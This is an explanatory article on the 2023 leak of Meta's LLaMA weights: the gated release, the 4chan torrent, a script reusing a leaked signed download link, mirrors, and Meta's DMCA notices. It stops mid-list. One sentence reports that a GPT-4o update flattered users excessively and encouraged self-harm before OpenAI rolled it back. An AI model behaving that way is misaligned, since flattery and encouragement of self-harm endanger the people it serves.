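# The 2023 LLaMA weight leak and Meta's takedown attempts

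## What LLaMA was and how Meta controlled access to it

LLaMA is a family of large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced it on 24 February 2023 and gave the model files only to researchers it approved. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the link spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. On 6 March, Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models for its users. On 20 March, it sent a copyright notice to GitHub, which stores software projects, and GitHub complied the next day. In June, two US senators asked Meta to account for the release. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, under terms that allowed many commercial uses.

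### What is in a model file

A language model converts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents the tokens as numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The model weights are the learned numbers in that calculation. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. When training ends, the developer saves them to disk as an ordinary file.

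Someone who has that file needs little else to run the model. LLaMA's other parts were a small file for converting text to tokens and the code that performs the calculation, and Meta had published the code for anyone to use. A user points the code at the folder with the weights, and the model runs without contacting Meta, so Meta cannot shut it off. A copy works exactly as well as the original because it consists of the same numbers.

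A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw a harmful update. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the model after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it released the weights, which users now download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

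Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer can publish a corrected version of downloadable weights but cannot make anyone install it. They call such releases irreversible, but note that companies such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they store, which is relevant to everything Meta did after the leak. Deletion makes a model harder to find and is a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person can still get the model from someone who kept or re-uploaded a copy.

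LLaMA spread by torrent and through hosts. In a torrent, downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single server holds the file. A host is a company that stores users' files, makes them available, and can delete them. The hosts here were chiefly Hugging Face and GitHub. A project's folder on a host is a repository, another user's linked copy of that folder is a fork, and a full copy of the files on another server is a mirror.

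People who have a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often on a small number of examples, and produces a new set of weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file and lets the model run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of accuracy. The smallest LLaMA model takes up about 13 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits, small enough to fit in an ordinary laptop's memory.

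### The four models

Meta trained LLaMA in four sizes, each named after its approximate number of weights in billions. The third is called 33B in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), but 30B in Meta's download script. Later accounts of the leak use both names. The figures below come from the paper, except for the last column, which comes from Meta's code repository and gives the number of graphics chips (GPUs) across which the published code splits each model.

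| Model | Weights | Training text | GPU-hours to train | GPUs to run, by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 82,432 | 1 |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 135,168 | 2 |
| 33B (30B) | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 530,432 | 4 |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1,022,362 | 8 |

Training the largest LLaMA model took about three weeks on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, but someone with a copy of its weights could run the model without repeating that training.

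Touvron and colleagues cared more about the compute needed to run a model than about getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute, which had been the aim of earlier research. A small model trained on a great deal of text takes less compute to run than a large one of equal quality, so they trained small models for much longer than was usual. The recommended amount of training text for a model with 10 billion weights was about 200 billion tokens, but they found that their 7B model was still improving after a trillion. Training small models this way also made LLaMA unusually easy for outsiders to use once it leaked.

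All the training text came from sources the team described as publicly available. Two large collections of web pages, CommonCrawl and C4, made up 82% of the mixture. GitHub code, Wikipedia in 20 languages, and books supplied 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. The books came from Project Gutenberg, whose titles are out of copyright, and from Books3, part of a public dataset called the Pile.

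The claim that drew the most attention was that the 13B model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on most benchmarks (standard tests) with less than a tenth of GPT-3's 175 billion weights. The published scores support this. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests for which the paper lists both models. It trailed slightly on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning (80.1 against 81.0), and on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science (56.4 against 57.6). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%, though it was a little behind in the science and engineering part.

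That comparison has limited value because the team took GPT-3's scores from earlier publications instead of testing both models side by side, and because the original GPT-3 was no longer OpenAI's best model. The paper cites an MMLU score of 77.4% for a later OpenAI model, compared with 63.4% for LLaMA-65B. On many tests, LLaMA-65B performed about as well as PaLM and Chinchilla, the strongest models that Google and DeepMind had described. It scored lower than both on MMLU, and the team guessed that its training data included too few books and academic papers.

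LLaMA was also a raw model that Meta had not trained with human feedback to be helpful or to refuse harmful requests. It could therefore produce toxic or false text, and it was worse at following instructions than a chatbot. Its instruction-following was easy to improve with fine-tuning. In a brief experiment, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the 65B model on example instructions, and its MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%.

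The models of 2026, including many that anyone may download, far exceed LLaMA. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which Bengio and colleagues rate as comparable to o1 on a number of benchmarks. Users could reach o1 only through its developer, OpenAI. In March 2023 there was nothing like R1 to download, which is why people wanted the LLaMA files.

### Who could have the weights, and on what terms

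Meta's announcement of 24 February 2023, *Introducing LLaMA*, promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academic researchers, to people affiliated with organizations in government, civil society and academia, and to industry research laboratories, anywhere in the world. According to the instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, applicants filled in a Google form and, once Meta approved the request, received an email with a signed web address. They then pasted the address into Meta's download script, chose which model sizes to download, and ran the script.

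A signed address contains a code that the storage server checks before sending anything. The server doesn't check who is using the address, so anyone with a working link can use it. One approved user's link later leaked.

How hard Meta looked at applicants is uncertain. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that numerous commenters on Reddit described getting access without much questioning. Comments on Reddit are thin evidence. Still, even a careful reviewer would have had trouble with so broad an invitation, because the reviewer has to be right about everyone. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had only a one-in-1,000 chance of passing the files on. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (The numbers are invented, and real applicants would not all carry the same risk.)

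Approved users were bound by Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*. It gave them a free, worldwide license to reproduce, distribute and build on the software, "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". The license was personal: a user could not transfer it or grant it to others, and Meta could revoke it. Among the main prohibitions, users could not employ LLaMA for

- commercial or production purposes,
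- military purposes or nuclear technology,
- surveillance, including research on surveillance,
- biometric processing,
- anything that broke the law or infringed someone else's rights.

The same limits applied to anything users built from LLaMA and to the text it generated. Anyone who distributed a copy or a derivative had to include the license and Meta's copyright notice.

The license listed "distribute" among the permitted acts, so it did not ban all sharing. A researcher who passed the files to a colleague on the same project might have had an argument that this was allowed, but posting them for the whole world is very hard to describe as a person's own noncommercial research. The agreement covered any "computer program, algorithm, source code, object code, or software" that Meta supplied under it, but the word "weights" does not appear in the text. A breach ended the license automatically,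 and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice, but no clause required a former licensee to delete the files. Whether any of these terms bind someone who downloaded a leaked copy without agreeing to them is a separate question that depends partly on copyright.

Few people outside large companies could afford to train or run a large language model, which Meta argued held back work on understanding such models and on reducing bias, toxic output and misinformation. Meta said it was sharing LLaMA because smaller models would let more people take part in this research. It restricted access and used a noncommercial license "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse," but did not specify which misuses it had in mind. The two aims were in tension from the start, because giving more researchers a copy widened access but also raised the risk of misuse. After the leak, Fortune (2023) reported on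 8 March that Meta would continue its open research practices.

### Between a company's servers and an open download

Meta's announcement had LLaMA as a "public" release and the paper had the models as "released openly". Neither description fits well. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper that came out of Hugging Face in the same month as LLaMA, sets out six levels of access:

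1. fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model;
2. staged release, where the developer widens access over time;
3. hosted access, where people use the model through an app or website;
4. access through an API, an interface by which other programs send requests to the model;
5. downloadable, where users get the weights themselves;
6. fully open, where they also get the training data and everything else.

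At several of these levels, a developer can also choose whether to screen users. LLaMA was a gated release, meaning that Meta screened users before letting them download it. Open weights can be downloaded without screening. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) takes the usual meaning of "open-source" release to cover only ungated downloads and fully open systems, which excludes LLaMA.

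Meta's main competitors had stopped at the third and fourth levels. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noted that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models private and let people reach them only through consumer products or an API. A company that does this can watch for misuse, limit usage and close accounts, but outside researchers can study only what is available through the interface. Researchers who have the weights can examine the model's internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment on a version that never changes. Meta wanted to encourage this kind of research.

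But gating controls only who gets the first copy. Once approved users had downloaded LLaMA, they had the same technical powers as someone with open weights, and Meta's only remaining control was a legal promise. Solaiman had warned that gating is "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable systems, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot see whether someone has passed on the weights without permission. Solaiman still saw some use in gates, since they put an obstacle in the way. In 2022 Stability AI had planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a server before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. LLaMA's weights were on 4chan after seven days.

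## How the weights got out and spread

About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone publicly released its weights as a torrent. The files had come from an applicant Meta had approved. The torrent also included, apparently by mistake, the applicant's signed download address, so for a while other people could download LLaMA directly from Meta.

### The posts on 4chan and GitHub

A user called llamanon first posted the torrent in a thread on 4chan's technology board where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most exact time, around 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday 2 March 2023, but The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop both give the date as Friday 3 March.

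Time zones don't explain the difference between Thursday and Friday. At 9:45 p.m. in India, it was still Thursday in London, New York and California, and Friday had begun only further east, in places such as China and Japan. There may have been more than one post. According to Analytics India Magazine, llamanon offered only the 7B and 65B models, but a torrent in circulation by 5 March had all four models, and CyberScoop found a variety of torrents. Someone could have posted a fuller torrent on the Friday, although neither CyberScoop nor The Verge mentions a second post.

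The torrent turned up on Meta's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public repository by opening a "pull request", which is publicly visible even if the owner never accepts it. On 3 March, a user opened one to add the torrent to Meta's official instructions, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The request also linked to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the application process. The magazine mentions a further request with a torrent of an alternate set of weights. On 4 March, a user opened a request to add links to copies on Hugging Face.

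Visitors to Meta's page could now find a way to get the weights without applying, one click from the instructions for applying. A commenter on Slashdot, a technology news forum, responded to Vice's story by pointing out that the pull request with the torrent had been open for days, and wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt. The unanswered request is weak evidence of that, since GitHub normally leaves closed requests readable and closing it would have achieved little. Meta was also sending takedown requests to Hugging Face by 6 March, which would be odd if it wanted the files to spread.

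### The download link inside the torrent

Most of what is known about the next step comes from one participant, the independent AI researcher Shawn Presser. Presser had assembled Books3, the collection of books that Meta used in training LLaMA, while helping to start the research group EleutherAI. Presser answered The Verge's questions about the leak on 6 March and later published the whole exchange on GitHub under the username shawwn (shawwn, 2023).

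Presser had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Unwilling to wait, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found a download link that still worked. Whoever made the torrent had probably included Meta's download script with the signed link still in it. Meta's server sent Presser the files at up to 220 megabytes per second, and within about half an hour Presser was experimenting with the model.

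Presser then announced the discovery on Twitter and published llama-dl, a short script that used the leaker's address to fetch all four models. A user only had to paste one command into a terminal. The script's instruction page, *llama-dl* (shawwn, 2023), gives the full download time as 19 minutes and 21 seconds. Presser acknowledged that running a stranger's script is a good way to get a virus, so the command pointed to one fixed version of the script. That way, someone who broke into Presser's account could not swap in a different one.

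The address stopped working within about two hours of the announcement. Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, posted the news at 2:43 a.m. Chicago time on Sunday 5 March (12:43 a.m. at Meta's headquarters in California). Presser concluded that Meta had shut the link off. The timing makes that likely, but Meta did not publicly confirm it, and a company can also set signed addresses to expire on a schedule.

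If Meta did close the link, it acted quickly once Presser had publicized it. But the address had already been in a public torrent for at least a day, and for more than two and a half days if llamanon's Thursday post already contained it. Anyone at Meta who downloaded the torrent and opened the script would have seen the address. Presser was surprised that nobody else seemed to have noticed it.

### The mirror, and why free transfer mattered

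People who had downloaded the files before the link closed still had them, and Presser had a full set. By shawwn's account, the link went down at around 2 a.m. during a party, and Presser ran to the basement to copy everything to R2, Cloudflare's storage service. It took 90 minutes to finish the mirror and change the script to use it. The updates on the llama-dl page are 75 minutes apart, at 2:43 and 3:58 a.m., which is consistent with that account if Presser started work a little before posting the first update.

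Finding somewhere to put large files is easy, but letting many people download them can be expensive. Storage companies usually charge an "egress fee" for each gigabyte (GB) that leaves their servers, and the person who stores the files has to pay it. At nine cents per gigabyte, a common list price at large cloud companies, the arithmetic for LLaMA's 235 gigabytes is

- one full download: 235 × $0.09 = about $21,
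- 1,000 full downloads: about $21,000,
- 10,000 full downloads: about $212,000.

Cloudflare charged no egress fee on R2. Such fees rise with the number of downloads, and a popular mirror would have left a private person with a ruinous bill. Presser had run into the problem before, when trying to distribute a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for a chess project, and had since seen someone else use R2 to share a model.

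The number of people who used the mirror is unknown. Presser assumed that thousands did because the tweet announcing it had more than 140,000 views by 6 March, but views don't measure downloads.

Presser also argued that the script made little difference, because "determined hackers" could already get the model from the torrent. That was true of determined people, but llama-dl spared everyone else from having to find the torrent, install a program for it and wait for other users to send the pieces. Meta could also act against llama-dl, because GitHub could remove the script and Cloudflare could remove the mirror. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against the script.

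### How long the files took to copy

The complete set came to 235,164,838,073 bytes. Some accounts give 219 gigabytes for the same files, because many computers count a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes instead of a billion. Nearly all of it was weights, and the file for converting text to tokens took up half a megabyte.

The last version of the page by shawwn, in *llama-dl*, gives a speed of about 11 MB/s for the torrent and 40 MB/s for the Cloudflare mirror. Dividing the size by the speed gives the time:

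- torrent: 235,164,838,073 ÷ 11,000,000 = 21,379 seconds, or 5 hours 56 minutes,
- mirror: 235,164,838,073 ÷ 40,000,000 = 5,879 seconds, or 98 minutes.

Presser measured a time of 98 minutes and 13 seconds for the mirror on a server in Chicago. The same calculation works for each model separately, using the file sizes Presser listed.

| Model | Weight files | Size | Time at 11 MB/s | Time at 40 MB/s |
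|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 13.5 GB | 20 min | 6 min |
| 13B | 2 | 26.0 GB | 39 min | 11 min |
| 30B | 4 | 65.1 GB | 1 h 39 min | 27 min |
| 65B | 8 | 130.6 GB | 3 h 18 min | 54 min |
| All four | 15 | 235.2 GB | 5 h 56 min | 98 min |

The 65B model, which few people had the hardware to run, made up more than half of the torrent's total size. Someone who wanted only the 7B model could download it in 20 minutes at the torrent's speed. Users soon made smaller converted versions, which were even faster to share.

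Presser gave two figures for how long the torrent took to download: about 6 hours on the llama-dl page and more than 16 hours in the interview. Both may be right, because a torrent's speed depends on how many people are sharing it at that moment and how fast their connections are. Transferring 235 gigabytes in 16 hours requires an average of about 4 MB/s, and a download that starts slowly can speed up as other people finish theirs and share complete copies.

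The mirror's advantage was also smaller for people at home than for people with rented servers. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can receive at most 12.5 MB/s, so the full set takes at least 5 hours and 14 minutes to download, however fast the server is.

### Why the torrent kept running

Because llama-dl relied on a single link from Meta, it stopped working for everyone once the server refused that address. It stayed broken until Presser gave it a new source.

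A torrent works differently. The program that creates one divides the files into pieces and calculates a fingerprint for each piece, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the piece. Each downloader's program then

1. finds other people who are sharing the same torrent,
2. collects different pieces from different people,
3. checks every piece against its fingerprint and throws away any that do not match,
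4. sends the pieces it already has to others who need them.

People who have the complete files and keep sharing them are called seeders. Suppose a torrent has 50 seeders and a company persuades 49 to stop. Downloads become slower, but the last seeder can still supply every piece, and each person who finishes downloading can become a seeder. Many torrents use a server called a tracker to help users find one another, but the tracker does not hold the files, and common torrent programs can find other users without it.

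Meta could close its own link without affecting anyone sharing the torrent. To stop the torrent, it would have had to get every one of them to quit, in whatever country they lived, and make sure that nobody with a copy started again. The main weakness of torrents is neglect, because if nobody online has a particular piece, downloads stall until someone with that piece comes back. One commenter below Vice's story on Slashdot complained that the LLaMA torrent had no seeders, and another replied that it did now.

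Users understood that a hosting site was more convenient, but that a torrent would still be available if the host complied with a takedown request. On a Hugging Face page for a model file, edmundronald posted a request titled *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?* Another user was puzzled, since downloads from Hugging Face were already fast. The reply was that a torrent would protect against Meta having the page removed with a copyright notice.

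### Checking that the files were genuine

A file from an anonymous message board could be fake, incomplete or malicious. At least two people compared the leaked files with Meta's own.

Presser's check used the leaker's link. After downloading the models from Meta's server, Presser pointed a torrent program at the folder and told it to join the torrent. The program compared the files with the torrent's fingerprints and began seeding immediately, which meant that every file matched. The weights in the torrent were therefore the same as those that Meta's server was sending out. (The test also gave the torrent another seeder, with files fresh from Meta.)

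The second check did not depend on that link. Several AI researchers who had downloaded the leaked system told The Verge that they considered it legitimate. One of them, the machine learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, compared it with the official version that Meta distributed and confirmed that they matched. Together, the two checks leave little doubt that the leaked system was genuine.

Other evidence was weaker. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that a user tweeted on 4 March that they had finished downloading the torrent and loaded the 7B model into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that Presser showed The Register, a technology news site, screenshots of the model writing text. The tweet and screenshots show that the download contained a working language model, but not that it was an unaltered copy of Meta's.

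The model's output at first raised doubts about its quality. Analytics India Magazine quotes an answer about the meaning of life that starts with being happy and then turns to the speaker's small group of girlfriends. For several days, the prevailing view on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad. Presser was inclined to agree after finding that the 30B model seemed unable to identify Captain Picard of *Star Trek*.

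Presser came to blame the settings in Meta's published code. The code picks each token using probabilities calculated by the model, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Presser thought Meta's value of 0.8 was too high and preferred 0.7. The code also lacked a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, so the model tended to repeat itself. With these and other changes, Presser found the output close to GPT-3's and got the largest model to produce a long, mostly accurate autobiography of the android Data, also from *Star Trek*. This was an enthusiast's impression after a few hours of use, not a controlled test, but it meant that the weights were fine and anyone could fix the problem by changing the code. On 7 March, Presser added a note to the llama-dl page directing users to the improved settings.

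### What Meta said

Meta neither confirmed nor denied that the files were real, and it refused to answer The Verge's questions about their authenticity or origin. In a statement to several outlets, it acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The Verge attributed the remark about circumvention to Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, and Vice attributed the statement to a spokesperson.

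The word "tried" in Meta's statement understated what had happened. By the time Vice published the statement on 7 March, people had been downloading the weights without approval for days, and Meta had already asked Hugging Face to remove copies. The Register, in *LLaMA drama as Meta's mega language model leaks*, took the statement to mean that Meta stood by its way of distributing the model. Meta would therefore still require applications for access, even though the weights were already available without one.

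Vice described the leak as the first time that a major technology company's proprietary AI model had reached the public in this way. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion weights had leaked the year before, but that company was a start-up. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably reduce trust between companies such as Meta and academics, and that disregarding good-faith attempts to share technology would make future releases harder. Presser, who had helped to start EleutherAI, took the opposite view and wanted individual hackers to have the same tools as professional researchers.

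### Whether Meta could identify the leaker

Leaving a download link in the torrent was a mistake that sped up the leak, but it also gave Meta a possible way to identify the leaker. Presser understood that Meta generated a separate link for each person it approved, so if Meta kept a list of those links, it could look up who had received this one. Presser expected Meta to do this and thought the leaker was unlikely to be an employee, since the link looked like one sent to an outside applicant. Presser was guessing at how Meta's system worked, but the guess is reasonable because Meta had to email the link to someone and so probably had a record of the recipient.

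Analytics India Magazine went further, reporting that Meta had put a unique identifier in the model to catch leakers. This was probably a garbled account of the link. If Meta had hidden a different mark in each user's weights, the leaked files would have differed from other people's official copies, but Di Ferrante found that they matched. Presser's test cannot settle the question, because it compared the torrent with files from the leaker's own link, and both would have contained any personal mark. The Verge does not explain how Di Ferrante made the comparison, so a subtle mark is not completely ruled out, but the forgotten link is enough to explain the story.

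A link also identifies only an account, so Meta would have needed more evidence, such as records from a university network or 4chan, to prove who had made the torrent. The approved applicant could have posted the files, but so could a colleague with access to the same computer or someone who had broken into it. An applicant could also have given a false name.

No public report names the leaker or describes Meta suing anyone over the leak. A few days after the post, Analytics India Magazine saw no sign that Meta had acted against llamanon. Meta may have traced the link and responded privately, for example by ending the applicant's license.

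Presser had predicted that Meta would leave ordinary downloaders alone. On the llama-dl page, Presser conceded that knowingly using someone else's private link might be illegal, but argued that Meta would damage its reputation among researchers if it pursued people for trying a model it advertised as open. Presser warned that anyone who built a paid service on the weights should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers.

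## How Meta's takedown notices worked

Meta could not stop people from sharing the torrent, but it could write to the companies that stored copies of LLaMA or helped people find them. It used section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that lets copyright owners ask a host to remove a user's files without first going to court. Meta's notice to Hugging Face dates from 6 March 2023 and its notice to GitHub from 20 March. Hugging Face opened a public discussion, and copies of LLaMA were still on its site years later. GitHub had disabled 403 repositories by 21 March, although the one Meta had named contained no weights.

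### What the law asks of each side

A host can be liable for copyright infringement when its users upload other people's work. GitHub notes that a single claim can carry damages of up to $150,000, a risk that grows with every user. Under Section 512's safe harbor, a host that promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice does not owe the copyright owner damages for what the user uploaded.

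A takedown notice must

- identify the copyrighted work,
- identify the material that allegedly infringes it and where on the site to find it,
- give the sender's contact details and signature,
- state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use,
- state that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

In the oath at the end of that list, the sender swears only to having authority to act for the owner. The claim of infringement rests on an unsworn statement of belief, so a sender who is sincerely wrong about the law does not commit perjury. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, a person who knowingly makes a materially false claim of infringement can owe damages. But in 2023 it was an open question whether copyright covers model weights, and a company that sincerely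 believed it did would not have been lying, even if a court later disagreed.

GitHub does not judge the dispute either. It checks that a notice has the required parts and leaves the merits to the two sides and their lawyers. It asks copyright owners to investigate and consider fair use, which permits some copying without a license, before they send a notice, and suggests that they contact the user first. A host may lawfully refuse a notice, but it then loses the safe harbor for that material and has to defend itself if the owner sues. Section 512 also protects the host if a user complains of a mistaken removal, as long as the host follows the rules for restoring material. Removing the material first is therefore the safe choice for a host, which has little reason to risk a lawsuit over most free repositories.

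A user can contest a takedown by sending a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* requires the user to identify the disabled material, give a name, telephone number and physical address, and agree that a US federal court may hear the case. The user must also swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the material was removed because of "mistake or misidentification". Users have argued, for example, that the sender does not own the copyright, that they have a license, or that their use is fair.

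This oath is broader than the sender's because it covers the user's belief about the dispute itself. The sender swears only to having authority to act for the copyright owner. Filing a counter-notice also makes it harder to stay anonymous. GitHub removes personal details before publishing a counter-notice, but it may give the complete version to the company that complained. A person who had put LLaMA online under a pseudonym would have risked revealing their name and address to Meta and being sued.

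The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner, who must then sue to keep the material offline. Under section 512, the host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the owner reports having filed a suit. (GitHub's guides give the period as "10-14 days", without "business".) Hugging Face's current policy is similar. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, the owner has 14 US business days to start legal action, after which Hugging Face may restore the content.

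A more recent case went through this whole process. In December 2025, Take-Two Interactive, the publisher of the *Grand Theft Auto* games, sent GitHub a notice against Multi Theft Auto, a modification of one of the games. GitHub received a counter-notice dated 22 December. Take-Two did not sue, and GitHub restored the project, as TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* reported. GitHub did not need to decide who was right, because only a court does that, and only if someone sues.

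### Hugging Face's public discussion

Hugging Face keeps a public log of the takedown notices it receives. The log gives the date and sender of each notice, along with a file, but has no column for the outcome. It has 15 entries from June 2022 to July 2024. The sixth, dated 6 March 2023, is the only one from Meta.

Hugging Face's staff posted a message in a thread titled *Legal issue(s)* on one repository's discussion page, rather than simply deleting the repositories. They wrote that Meta had requested a takedown and that they were investigating. They asked the repository's owner and Meta to comment, if possible "publicly here for accountability and transparency". The message also linked to a discussion of a copy uploaded by a user called ricecake, so the investigation covered at least two repositories.

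Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, shared the message, and Vice quoted it. Vice described it as an update from GitHub, but the text comes from the Hugging Face thread, and Meta did not send its notice to GitHub until almost two weeks later.

The uploader replied politely that the repository was "merely a dataset dump" and that they had no intention of infringing anyone's copyright. They then suggested that the staff might be interested in two other repositories: ricecake's, which they had already linked to, and a conversion of the 65B model by an account called decapoda-research. The defense was weak, because copyright infringement does not depend on intent and a dump of LLaMA's files was exactly what Meta was complaining about. In replying, the uploader also showed readers of a page about removing LLaMA where to find another copy.

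Meta did not reply in the thread, which contains no decision. It had little reason to reply, since section 512 does not require a copyright owner to argue its case to the host or the public. The discussion carried some legal risk for Hugging Face. A host that wants the safe harbor must act "expeditiously" once it has a valid notice. The law does not define that word in hours or days, which leaves room for a short investigation, but a delay of several months is much harder to justify.

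### Which copies stayed on Hugging Face

A notice applies to the material it identifies, and section 512 does not oblige a host to search its servers for other copies, so the owner has to find them. The survival of some copies therefore does not prove that Hugging Face refused to remove them. But a host can also lose its protection if it ignores facts that make an infringement obvious, and the uploader had pointed Hugging Face's staff to decapoda-research's files. It is debatable whether a remark like that makes infringement obvious, particularly for files whose copyright status is uncertain.

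Decapoda-research had converted LLaMA to the format used by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models, which made the files convenient for the library's existing users. Another user, baffo32 (2023), kept a copy of the 7B conversion and the original's record of changes in *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf*. That record goes back to at least 5 March, the day before Meta's notice. On 8 March, the account behind the conversion deleted an earlier version as "unreliable" and uploaded a new one, and on 9 March it adjusted the settings. The record shows no sign that Meta's request worried whoever ran the account.

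The original was still available on 30 May 2023, 85 days after Meta's notice, when linhvu (2023) copied it with its history as *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf*. The original later disappeared, but the date and reason are uncertain. Hugging Face may have deleted it, or the account's owner may have taken it down. Hugging Face's log contains no second notice from Meta, which is slight evidence against a new formal request. However, Meta could have written informally, and the notice of 6 March may already have covered these files.

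By then it mattered less, because other people had copies on the same site. On 7 March, apparently in 2024, an automated account proposed adding a version of baffo32's copy in safetensors, a weight-storage format that cannot carry hidden programs. Making that version required the existing weights, so the files must still have been there.

The person who had answered Hugging Face's staff also had a separate repository for the 7B model, *LLaMA-7B*, by nyanko7 (2023). It dates from 4 March 2023 and its page was still on the site in November 2024, though that is not good evidence that every weight file survived. The page is labeled "openrail", a family of licenses that let anyone use a model subject to certain restrictions. Meta had not released LLaMA under any such license, so the label was misleading.

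Hugging Face listed two other conversions in the summer of 2026. One was a 13B model in Gene Ruebsamen's account. The other was a 7B model whose page reproduced Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card*, including the noncommercial license and the advice to send questions to Meta's GitHub repository.

| Copy on Hugging Face | Model | Latest evidence of it | Time since Meta's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| decapoda-research's original | 7B | 30 May 2023 | 85 days |
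| baffo32's copy | 7B | March 2024 (apparently) | 1 year |
| nyanko7's upload | 7B | November 2024 | 20 months |
| Ruebsamen's conversion | 13B | June 2026 | 39 months |
| Conversion with Meta AI's card | 7B | August 2026 | 41 months |

These are the latest dates for which there is evidence, so any of the copies may have stayed online longer. The table also leaves out copies that Hugging Face removed quickly, because deleted repositories leave little evidence. The table therefore doesn't show that Meta's notice had no effect on the site. It is unclear, for example, what happened to ricecake's copy.

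Some people who shared the weights tried to respect Meta's terms, or at least to appear to. Featherless AI, a company that runs downloadable models for its customers, lists a 7B copy meant only for people who already had Meta's approval but had lost their files or could not convert them. Everyone else was supposed to apply through Meta's form. This repeated Meta's access restriction but relied on visitors to be honest about whether they had approval.

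### The notice against llama-dl

On GitHub, Meta targeted llama-dl, the repository with Shawn Presser's download script. OpSec Online, a brand and copyright protection company, wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf. GitHub published the letter, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), with personal details removed. It contains brief versions of the statements that section 512 requires.

| What the law requires | What OpSec wrote |
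|---|---|
| The copyrighted work | "LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI)", with a link to Meta's announcement |
| The material and its location | The address of the llama-dl repository |
| A good-faith belief | That neither the owner, its agent nor the law had authorized the use |
| An oath | That OpSec had authority to act for the owner of an exclusive right |

OpSec did not specify which part of LLaMA llama-dl had infringed. The name could cover the weights, the code, the file for converting text to tokens, or all three. The complaint was presumably about the weights, since Meta had already published the code on GitHub, but the word "weights" does not appear in the letter. OpSec also did not explain why Meta owned a copyright in the weights, and Section 512 does not require it to.

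The bigger difficulty is that the llama-dl repository did not contain the weights. A copy that someone saved on a private server has two files, a script called llama.sh and shawwn's instructions for running it. GitHub stored these few kilobytes of text, and the script downloaded the 235 gigabytes of weights, first from Meta's own server and then from Presser's mirror at Cloudflare.

OpSec's letter accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's content, which was broad enough to cover llama-dl because the script did facilitate downloading. The letter was probably a template for films and television with LLaMA's name filled in, since nobody streams model weights and another sentence forbids people to "exhibit" Meta's property.

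Complaints of this kind have a legal basis. GitHub warns in its guide for people writing counter-notices that distributing software can be infringement if it induces others to infringe. Llama-dl's instruction page gave a command for downloading all of LLaMA and had no other purpose, so Meta had a serious argument that the page encouraged unlawful copying, but only if copyright protects the weights. Otherwise, there was no infringement to encourage. OpSec did not make this argument in the letter and was not required to.

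Meta could have tried another part of the DMCA, which prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. That might seem the more natural complaint about a script that had started out using another person's private download link. Under GitHub's policy it is also the slower one. A sender must describe

- the technical measure,
- how it controls access to the work,
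- how the project gets around it.

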